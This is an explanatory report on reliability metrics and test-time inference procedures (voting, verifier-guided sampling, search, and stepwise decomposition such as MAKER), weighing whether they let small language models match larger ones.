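# Whether better inference procedures can close the reliability gap between small and large language models

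## Small and large models, and what it means for one to be reliable

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights. These are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. Models with more parameters tend to make fewer errors, but they need more memory and more computation for each word, so they cost more to run. A developer who wants to cut costs or keep data on a customer's own phone has good reason to choose a small model, but also to worry about its mistakes.

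One remedy is to change how people use the small model without changing the model itself. A developer can ask it the same question ten times and take the most common answer, split a long job into short steps and check each one, or write better instructions. Researchers disagree about how close these methods can bring a small model to the reliability of a large one. Some of that disagreement is about facts, and some comes from loose use of the words "small", "reliable" and "gap".

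### How small is small

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is roughly proportional to its parameter count. At the common 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) gives about 8.1 gigabytes for a 4-billion-parameter model and 16.4 for an 8-billion one. Engineers can store each parameter in fewer bits, but there is a limit to how far they can reduce them. Even at one byte each, 70 billion parameters take about 70 gigabytes, while mainstream phones offer 2 to 6. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) puts the practical limit for these phones at roughly 4 billion parameters.

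There is no agreed cut-off for what counts as a small language model. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile app, sets the cut-off at 3 billion parameters, while *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) includes models of up to 14 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough there to serve one user. It counts most models below 10 billion parameters as small under that definition, as of 2025. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also defines small models by the hardware that can run them.

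Ten billion parameters is a workable dividing line, but "small" and "large" are still relative. Comparing a 4-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion one from the same family is a much easier test than comparing it with a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market. Companies do not disclose the sizes of their frontier models, so outsiders cannot calculate how much larger they are than a small model. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which ranks models by accuracy per billion parameters, lists "N/A" for the frontier models.

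### Changing the model and changing its use

Inference means running a model after it has been trained. An inference procedure leaves the model's weights fixed but can change the prompt, the number of answers the model generates, the checks on those answers, and the order of the steps. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on examples of a particular task. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers some methods that update the weights while the model is in use, and others that add worked examples to the input, sample many answers, prompt the model to correct itself, or search through branching lines of reasoning. This report counts only methods that leave the weights fixed as inference procedures.

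Many procedures rely on a verifier, a program or model that judges whether a candidate answer or a single step is correct. The verifier can be a set of software tests or a second trained model. If the second model is larger than the one it checks, it is hard to claim that the small model did the work alone.

To do more than answer, such as running code or editing a database, a model needs software that builds its prompts, carries out its tool calls and determines when to stop. This software is called the harness, or scaffold, and the model and harness together make an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that any evaluation of "an agent" measures the harness and the model together.

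Published comparisons often fail to separate the effects of a model's weights from those of the inference procedure. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* compares fine-tuned small models with frontier models that had neither fine-tuning nor worked examples. Its results are evidence about what fine-tuning can do for a small model, but not about what an inference procedure could do for the same model without fine-tuning.

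### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, explain why this definition is hard to apply to language models. People disagree about what counts as a failure, since an agent can reach the right outcome unsafely. Users can ask for almost anything, so there is no fixed set of requests over which to compute a failure rate. The surrounding software and data also keep changing. As a working substitute, they propose twelve measures under four headings, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

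Consistency means getting the same result from the same request. Their example is an airline's refund agent that, given the same policy and facts, approves a claim in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two. To score consistency, they run each task several times, find the share p of successes, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. A task scores 1 with five successes in five runs, 0.36 with four, and 0.04 with three. Other consistency measures track whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether its costs stay stable.

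Robustness is stability when conditions change in ways that should not matter. For example, an agent that can book a flight for "Friday morning" should also be able to book one for "Friday AM". To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues reword the instructions, rename or reorder the fields in the data, or make a tool fail. They then divide the new accuracy by the original, capping the result at 1.

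Predictability concerns a model's stated confidence. In a calibrated model, answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. But if a model is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its user can't tell which answers to check. A separate measure, discrimination, is how often a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, combines calibration and discrimination.

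Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, to mean how bad an agent's failures are. Two file-management agents may both succeed on 80% of tasks, but one fails by misplacing folders and the other by permanently deleting documents. The safety score is 1 minus the product of how often an agent violates rules and how severe the violations are on average. They leave safety out of their overall average because a long run of harmless behaviour would hide a rare disaster.

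These measures are deliberately separate from accuracy. A model that fails every task every time therefore earns a perfect consistency score, because (2 × 0 − 1)² is also 1. Consistent failure is no use to someone choosing between a small and a large model. For that choice, reliability has to mean being dependably right, so accuracy counts alongside repeatability, stability under rewording and well-calibrated confidence. Separating reliability from accuracy is still useful, since Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy and did not rise uniformly with model size.

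### One success in k tries, or k out of k

Two models can each succeed on 90% of attempts across a large set of tasks and still differ in reliability. An erratic model has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while a steady model always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. A test that runs each task once would give both a score of about 90%. If the test runs each task eight times, the erratic model gets all eight attempts right on only 0.9^8, or 43%, of tasks, and the steady model does so on 90%.

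Researchers measure this difference with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. With eight attempts, the erratic model's pass@8 is practically 100% and the steady model's is 90%, so the order of the two models reverses. The erratic model is more useful when a verifier can pick the good answer out of eight, as software tests can for code. If a customer receives whatever comes out first, the steady model is safer, and a developer can also find the tasks it always fails and route them elsewhere. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures capability by the success rate on single runs and reliability by the share of tasks that succeed on every run.

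Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k along with a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop or airline. GPT-4o, then among OpenAI's best models, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try and about 25% on all eight. (The notation is easy to muddle. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, print the 25% as "pass@8", which can never be lower than the single-try score.)

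GPT-4o is an old model now, but the arithmetic still applies. With a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 0.61^8, or 2%, of them. It actually did so on 25%, so it must have been close to certain on some tasks and poor on others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule: pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k, and equals it only when every task has the same chance of success. Anthropic's illustration, in which a 75% success rate gives a 42% chance of three successes in a row, is therefore exact for a single task and a lower bound for tasks of varying difficulty.

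Newer models show the same gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash got at least one of three attempts right on 54.2% of the 48 tasks in one category, and all three right on 31.2%.

To estimate these quantities, researchers run a task n times and count the c successes. The estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts must not affect later ones. If an agent cancels an order on its first run, someone must restore the database before the agent can be tested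 fairly on the same order.

### How errors build up over many steps

Most useful jobs have more than one step. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the result, the chance of finishing s steps correctly is p^s. At 99% per step, a model finishes a hundred steps correctly 37% of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same formula using the per-step error rate ε. The chance of success is (1 − ε)^s, which is at most e^(−εs), so it falls exponentially with the number of steps.

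*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for how long a task can be before success drops below a chosen rate. For a rate of 50%, the length is about ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Small differences between models on a single step can therefore become very large on a long task. A model with 98% accuracy per step finishes a 50-step job 36% of the time, while one with 99.5% accuracy finishes it 78% of the time.

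Both sides of the dispute can use this. It suggests that a slightly better large model will be much more reliable than a small one on long tasks, but also that a procedure which catches a few more errors at each step could make the small model much more reliable.

The formula's two assumptions often fail, however. Models sometimes notice and correct a mistake, which makes p^s too low. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per step falls as a task goes on, partly because models make more errors once their own earlier errors are in the context, which makes p^s too high. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) compares written procedures of 5 and 95 steps. The share of outputs that carried out the full number of steps fell by 54 and 57 percentage points for the two worst-affected models, and by only 7 for another. These shares overstate reliability, because only 36.9% of the outputs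 that seemed complete had every step correct.

### The gap, and two ways to measure it

The reliability gap is the difference in performance between a small and a large model on the same tasks, by whichever measure a study reports, often accuracy on a single run. Researchers can test whether a procedure closes the gap by applying it only to the small model (an unequal comparison) or to both models (an equal comparison), and the result can depend on which they choose.

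In a hypothetical example, a small model scores 60% on a test and a large one 85%. A procedure raises the small model to 80% and the large one to 92%.

| Who has the procedure | Small model | Large model | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 85% | 25 | 2.67 |
| Small only (unequal) | 80% | 85% | 5 | 1.33 |
| Both (equal) | 80% | 92% | 12 | 2.5 |

The procedure narrows the gap from 25 points to 5 in the unequal comparison, where only the small model uses it, but 12 points remain when both models do. The last column shows that the ratio of their error rates barely changes, because the procedure halves the small model's errors and nearly halves the large model's. The small model makes 2.67 times as many errors as the large one without the procedure (40% against 15%) and 2.5 times as many when both use it (20% against 8%).

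An unequal comparison is useful to a company that runs a large model without extra machinery and wonders whether a small model with some could replace it. The comparison becomes misleading when it is read as evidence that procedure can substitute for size. The Nvidia position paper, for instance, cites Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that calls outside tools and beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But GPT-3 had no tools, and Toolformer had extra training in using them. *Beyond the Model* (2026) comes closer to an equal comparison. It runs the same models under a minimal harness and under more elaborate ones, and finds that the elaborate harnesses help weaker models more than stronger ones.

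### Ceilings and floors

Even an equal comparison can mislead because of a ceiling effect. Scores cannot go above 100%, so stronger models have fewer points left to gain. In the invented case, the large model had 15 points left to gain and the small one had 40. Suppose a procedure halves every model's errors. A model at 60% rises to 80%, one at 90% to 95%, and one at 98% to 99%. The weakest model gains 20 points and the strongest gains 1, even though the procedure removed the same share of errors from each.

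*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tests five harnesses on models from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, scoring the results from 0 to 1. Under the best harness, Mingbird, the score starts at 0.664 and rises by 0.304 across the range of sizes. Under another, pi, it starts at 0.172 and rises by 0.72. But Mingbird's score could rise by only 0.336 before reaching the maximum, while pi's could rise by 0.828. As a share of that room, the gains are nearly the same, about 90% and 87%, so Mingbird's smaller raw gain doesn't show that a good harness makes model size matter much less.

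Floor effects occur at the other end of the scale. If a task is far beyond a model, no procedure may have a measurable effect, and the model may even look stable. On a second category in *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash scored zero on both pass@3 and pass^3, so the two measures matched. Khanal and colleagues warn that a score which barely changes as tasks get longer can mean the model does badly at every length. Yao and colleagues left models of 7 and 13 billion parameters out of *τ-bench* because the tasks were too hard. The procedure can also cause a floor. One harness in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* gained only 0.14 with model size, starting from a point where it rejected the small model's replies because of their format.

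When two models are both close to 100% reliable, the ratio of their error rates is more informative than the difference in percentage points. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, expect the step from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%. The first is a gain of 9 points and the second a gain of 0.9, but each cuts failures tenfold. However, these ratios rest on few failures. If one model fails one task on a 200-task test and another fails two, the ratio is 2, but the difference is quite possibly luck. It is safest to look at both figures, on tasks that neither model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

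### The two positions

Proponents of better inference procedures argue that small models already have enough ability for much of the work people want done, and that what's missing is a good way to draw it out. The Nvidia paper makes this argument about agents, whose subtasks tend to be narrow and repetitive. According to the paper, serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion, so a user can run many attempts and checks for the price of one large-model answer. On this view, many of a small model's errors are slips that voting, checking or clearer instructions can fix.

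The opposing view is that reliability depends mostly on size, and that a procedure can improve results only within limits set by the model. Sampling can select a right answer only if the model sometimes produces one. A harness also needs replies it can parse, and *Less Is More* describes small models cutting off their output midway or translating labels in a data file that software expects unchanged. Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts for a simple running sum, and the larger models still stayed correct for many more turns. A large model can also use the same procedure, which restores at least some of its lead.

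These positions can both be partly right. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on repairing real software faults. With the same harness, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. With GPT-4o as the model, the score ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. Changing the model had the larger effect, but the Claude models are a generation apart and their sizes are undisclosed, so the gain reflects better models and not simply bigger ones. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that a harness's value depends on the model and the task, which makes it harder to divide credit between model and harness. To separate the effects, researchers need crossed experiments, which run several models under each of several procedures, and a way to divide up the variation in the scores, such as generalizability theory.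 In the invented case above, the procedure halved the small model's errors, but the large model using the same procedure still made fewer than half as many errors as the small one.

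## The case for procedure: sampling many answers and choosing among them

A small model that gets a question wrong may get it right on another try. Software usually picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns, so two runs on the same question can reach different answers. Sampling procedures run the model many times and choose one answer, either the most common one or the one that scores best. How much this helps a small model depends mostly on how well the procedure chooses.

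### Majority voting

In majority voting, a model writes n separate solutions to one question, a program reads the final answer from each, and the procedure returns the most common answer. When the solutions contain step-by-step reasoning, researchers call this self-consistency, a method that *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) credits to Xuezhi Wang and colleagues (2023). Majority voting needs no second model, but it does need answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or option letters, so it doesn't work for essays.

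Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one with probability p on each independent attempt. With an odd number of votes, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of n, so each term is the chance of exactly k right votes. With 15 votes, the sum runs from 8 to 15, and if each vote has a 60% chance of being right, the majority has about a 79% chance. With 101 votes, the majority's chance rises to about 98%. But if p is 40%, taking the majority of 15 votes lowers the chance of a right answer to about 21%.

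Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on half of a test and a 40% chance on the other half. Single attempts score 50% on average, and so do majority votes of 15, which score 79% on the first half and 21% on the second. But voting makes the model more consistent, even on the questions it usually gets wrong. On the (2p − 1)² measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, consistency rises from 0.04 to 0.33 on both halves.

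With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time, the right answer will win given enough votes. If it gives one wrong answer 35% of the time, that answer will win instead. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the accuracy of voting settles at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. It also finds that the vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts.

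### Coverage: a right answer somewhere among the samples

Pass@n, also called coverage, is the chance that at least one of n attempts is right. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single attempt is right. A model with a 5% chance on a question has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 attempts. Voting would almost certainly miss that answer if the model tended to give some wrong answer more often.

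The formula applies to one question at a time. Bay and Yearick prove that using a model's average success rate in it overestimates coverage whenever questions differ in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, had an average success rate of 27%, which would imply 96% coverage in ten tries. Calculating coverage from its success rate on each problem gives only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

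With many more samples, the model wrote at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems (its coverage), but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%. Raising accuracy to the level of coverage requires a verifier that can recognise the correct answers.

### Best-of-N with a verifier

In best-of-N, the model writes N solutions to a question, a verifier scores each one, and the procedure returns the solution with the highest score. A common variant, best-of-N weighted, adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total, which makes it partly a vote. Suppose three solutions end in "12", with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one ends in "15", with a score of 0.9. Plain best-of-N returns 15, but the weighted version returns 12 because its scores add up to 1.3.

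Some verifiers, such as a set of software tests, only accept or reject a solution. With one of these, the procedure can keep sampling until a solution passes and return it, which is called resampling. Other verifiers are language models trained to give scores. An outcome reward model scores the finished solution, and a process reward model scores every step in it.

### Search guided by scores on partial solutions

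A process reward model can also guide generation before any solution is finished. Beam search takes a question, a number of candidates N and a branching number M. With N = 16 and M = 4, the language model writes 16 possible first steps, the reward model selects the best 4, and the language model writes 4 continuations of each, which makes 16 again. This repeats until the solutions are complete, and best-of-N then picks the final answer.

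Two variations address weaknesses of this scheme. Lookahead search writes a few further steps before scoring each candidate, which should make the scores more accurate but uses more computation. Diverse verifier tree search splits the candidates into separately searched trees, so that one promising but mistaken opening can't displace the rest. Another option is to choose each step by voting, which needs no scorer. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several strategies on eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that none was consistently best.

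### An early test against a model 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made the trade-off between model size and sampling a central question of *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They tested PaLM 2-S*, an old Google model, on 500 MATH problems, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them. Beam search beat best-of-N when the model could make only a few attempts, but the advantage shrank and often reversed with larger budgets. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the problems.

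This was partly because a stronger search finds more solutions that the scorer overrates, as well as more good ones. Some searches produced repetitive steps that added nothing, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps, because the scorer rated these highly. Lookahead search, the most powerful method, performed worst for a given amount of computation.

Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that gave a single answer, matching total computation, including training. Under this match, the small model can use M + 3(M − 1)/R times its normal computation per answer, where M is the size ratio and R is the number of words generated in use divided by the number read in training. That is about 258 times for a lightly used model (R = 0.16) but only about 16 times for a heavily used one (R = 22). The small model generally did better on easy and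 medium questions or when use was light, while the larger model did better on hard questions or when use was heavy.

This was good evidence that a better inference procedure can replace some model size, but the conditions favoured the small model. The larger model used no such procedure. The experiment sorted questions by difficulty using the correct answers, which nobody has in ordinary use, and its count of computation left out the sorting. One branch of the experiment also fine-tuned the small model to revise its answers, which changes the model itself.

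### A 1-billion-parameter model against one of 405 billion

The best-known claim for sampling comes from Liu, Gao and colleagues in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (February 2025). They applied best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and AIME24, which has 30 harder ones.

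With 512 attempts per problem, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 72.2% on MATH-500, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 71.4% with one attempt. On AIME24, the small model did worse, solving 3 problems (10.0%) to the large model's 7 (23.3%). It had solved 5 in its standard set-up, so the larger budget brought no gain there. The 3-billion-parameter Llama's results are better evidence for sampling. It beat the 405-billion-parameter model by 75.6% to 71.4% on MATH-500 and by 9 problems to 7 on AIME24, though a difference of two problems could easily be luck.

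Liu and colleagues also gave models of different sizes the same treatment on MATH-500, which makes an equal comparison possible:

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Best scored procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

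The gap between the smallest and largest Qwen models shrinks from 52 points to 15 when both use the scored procedure. The ratio of their error rates also falls, from 4.2 to 2.9, so the ceiling on scores does not explain all of the narrowing. Voting alone narrows the gap only to 40 points, so most of the small model's improvement depends on the scorer.

The scorers were separate models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen reached 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter scorer and the 91.0% in the table with a 72-billion-parameter scorer, about ten times its own size. The 1-billion-parameter Llama also relied on a larger model. It did not always mark its final answer in the required format, so Liu and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to extract its answers.

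In their computation table, the 3-billion-parameter Llama uses 3.07 × 10^17 arithmetic operations to produce its answers, and the 405-billion-parameter one uses 4.25 × 10^17. The table lists only the models that write the solutions, not the scorers. Reading a word takes a scorer roughly as much computation per parameter as writing one takes the model. A 7-billion-parameter scorer that reads every solution once would therefore bring the small model's total to about 10 × 10^17, more than twice the large model's. If training is included, the small model still uses far less computation overall, since its training took about 225 times less.

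Scorers also transfer badly. Searches by the 8-billion-parameter Llama did worse than plain majority voting when guided by two of the scorer families, which had been trained on other models' solutions. To reproduce the main result, a developer needs a scorer that suits both the model and the task.

### What voting achieves without a scorer

*Scaling over Scaling* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested voting, with no outside help, on reasoning models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had been trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, a vote over 32 attempts raised the 1.5-billion model's score from 74.2% to 83.6%, just above the 82.0% that the 7-billion model scored with a single answer. The same procedure raised the 7-billion model's score to 86.8%. On the 2024 AIME problems, voting raised the 1.5-billion model's score from 30.0% to 53.3%, still below the 56.7%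 that the 7-billion model scored without voting.

In their results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, extra votes barely changed the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score, which was 39.4% with 4 votes, 39.9% with 8 and 39.4% with 32. Meanwhile, coverage climbed from 71.7% to 96.5%. Some of that coverage comes from luck, because the questions have four options and 32 blind guesses would almost always include the right one. The 7-billion-parameter model had lower coverage at 32 attempts (90.4%) but a much higher voting score (56.6%).

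In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) tested nine procedures on 13 models that answer questions about images, using six benchmarks. They found that small models that follow instructions well gained the most. On WeMath, a mathematics test, voting raised the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 35.5% to 64.3%. But a single answer with step-by-step reasoning scored 55.9%, so the vote itself added only about 8 of the 29 points.

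Voting raised the 32-billion-parameter version from 66.0% to 80.4%. The gap between the two models fell from 31 points to 16, but the ratio of their error rates barely changed, from 1.90 to 1.82. The 4-billion version with voting scored 74.3%, beating the 32-billion version's 66.0% when answering directly. But when the 32-billion version reasoned first, a single answer scored 79.4% and took 12 seconds on average, compared with 45 for the 4-billion version's vote.

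Extra reasoning often lowered accuracy on questions that only required looking at the picture. On RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding, step-by-step reasoning lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65.1% to 60.7%. Having the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL refine its own answers lowered its accuracy from 69.7% to 49.7%. Sammani and colleagues found that models draw on the image mainly at the start of a response and then rely increasingly on their own text. When they deleted the image data after about 200 generated tokens (words or parts of words), accuracy hardly changed. A long answer can therefore drift from what the picture shows.

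### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

If a verifier rejects a correct solution, the model only has to try again, but if the verifier accepts a wrong one, a false positive, the search ends with an error. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives limit what resampling can achieve, however much computation is used.

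Iyengar gives the exact chance of returning a correct answer to one question after N attempts as (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N), where a is the share of attempts that are both correct and accepted, and s is the share that are accepted, whether correct or not. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the chance approaches a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Suppose a hypothetical small model is right on 20% of attempts, and the tests used to check it pass every right answer and one in ten wrong ones. The tests then pass 28% of attempts, the 20% that are right and another 8% that are wrong. Choosing an answer that passes gives a 69% chance of a correct result with ten attempts and 71% with unlimited attempts. A larger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt is still more reliable, even without tests.

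Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, each with a modest set of original tests and a much more thorough extended set. The original tests served as the verifier, and the extended ones determined whether a solution was correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the extended ones more often. Several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. In one false positive, the program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers. The program passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

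More attempts can even make results worse when errors are harmful. Easy tasks tend to pass within a few tries, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a passing solution is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined this way.

Iyengar later confirmed a link between capability and false positives on three code benchmarks, but measured a different quantity, the share of a model's wrong answers that pass the tests. This share rises with capability, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are near misses. The result is consistent with the finding that a weaker model's passing answers are more often wrong, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes overall. In the example above, if the tests passed a fifth of the larger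 model's wrong answers, twice the small model's rate, they would pass 84% of its attempts, and about 95% of those would be correct.

Defenders of sampling can point out that a ceiling of 71% is far above the 20% the small model started with, and that ten attempts achieve nearly all of the gain. Verifiers also differ greatly in how often they accept wrong answers. A proof checker, which confirms each step of a formal proof, has no false positives, and Stroebl and colleagues exempt it from their argument. Their experiments covered only programming tasks with human-written tests.

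Another reply is to improve the verifier. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which combines many unreliable verifiers into a better one. Weaver beat majority voting and reduced the gap between the correct answers a model can produce and those the procedure can pick out by 14.5% on average. But adding judges does not always help. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight language-model judges, in which case a majority vote lets through more errors. Repeated judging lowered the share of accepted answers that were correct on MATH-500, but not on GPQA.

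These replies work best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, as with formal proofs and code with thorough tests. They help less with questions whose answers only another language model can judge.

### When samples and models share their errors

The voting formula assumes that one wrong vote does not make another more likely. Bay and Yearick measured almost no dependence between repeated attempts by one model at the same question, so the assumption nearly holds in that case. But all the attempts are sampled from the same probability distribution, so if the model has learned a misconception, it affects every attempt.

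An obvious remedy is to poll different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models shared more errors if they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were of similar size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the study controlled for those factors.

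Voting can be much less accurate when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote also lost accuracy because it gave strong and weak models equal weight.

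*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how much error would remain with an unlimited number of voters. If each agent is right 80% of the time, voting would reduce the 20% error rate to between 4% and 18%, given typical error correlations between models from different families. If the agents' errors were independent, the rate would fall to zero.

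Averaging across models can still make results more repeatable. In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) had models of 7.5 to 36 billion parameters rate restaurant reviews, then averaged the ratings to rank the restaurants. Averaging made the choice of winner steadier, but the winner's lead could never exceed the largest lead any single model gave it.

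Supporters of voting have an answer in *Odds Law* (2026), which proves that a two-way vote still converges on the truth when voters share errors, as long as those errors never push the voters below an even chance of being right. Shared errors do slow the convergence severely. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters agree no more sharply than about ten independent ones. The proof does not cover questions where a shared misconception pushes the voters below an even chance.

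Developers can instead choose models that differ from each other. Iyengar shows that adding a second model raises coverage only if the second model does better on the questions the first still fails. By that test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B would make a poor pair even though they come from different companies, because their success rates on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80.

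*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes examining the reasoning behind answers instead of counting them, so that a minority answer can be chosen if its argument is sound. This requires an auditor that does not share the majority's mistake, and Kim and colleagues found that judges often share the mistakes of the models they grade. When they used one model's answers to grade other models, the less accurate models scored too high, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the judge had made the same error.

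## The case for procedure: breaking a task into small checked steps

Voting on finished answers fails on long tasks. A model that is 99% accurate at each step completes a thousand-step task without error in only 0.004% of attempts, so almost none of the answers being voted on are correct. Voting after every step can discard a wrong move before later steps build on it.

The best-known system of this kind is MAKER, which Cognizant's AI Lab built with the University of Texas at Austin. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that MAKER used a cheap OpenAI model to carry out a puzzle solution of 1,048,575 moves without error.

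### How MAKER works

MAKER first breaks the task into the smallest steps it can, usually one decision each, and makes separate model calls for each step. Each call receives only the instructions, the previous move and the current state of the task. The model returns its next move and the resulting state, which ordinary software passes to the next step. Because the context leaves out the reasoning behind earlier moves, a long record of past mistakes can't build up there and cause new ones.

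Small steps also make votes easy to compare. If each call covered 100 steps, many outputs would contain an error, and the wrong outputs could differ from each other almost anywhere. The number of calls needed to get matching correct outputs grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

MAKER then votes on each step by a rule called first-to-ahead-by-k. Software keeps sampling the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, a score of 3–0 or 4–1 settles the step, but 3–1 does not.

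Before voting, MAKER discards any output that is too long or breaks the required format and samples again, which its developers call red-flagging. They found that responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones. Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much. The main benefit was that discarding badly formatted outputs, instead of repairing them, reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Such repeated errors are the most likely to win a vote.

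### Why a small lead is enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong votes are for the same answer. Agreement among the wrong votes is the worst case, since scattered wrong votes are easier to outvote.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead and has probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. Whatever w is, the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has exactly one mirror image, so these are also the odds that the right answer wins, and its chance of winning is

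1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A task of s steps is free of errors only if the right answer wins at every step, so the chance of finishing without one is this expression raised to the power s.

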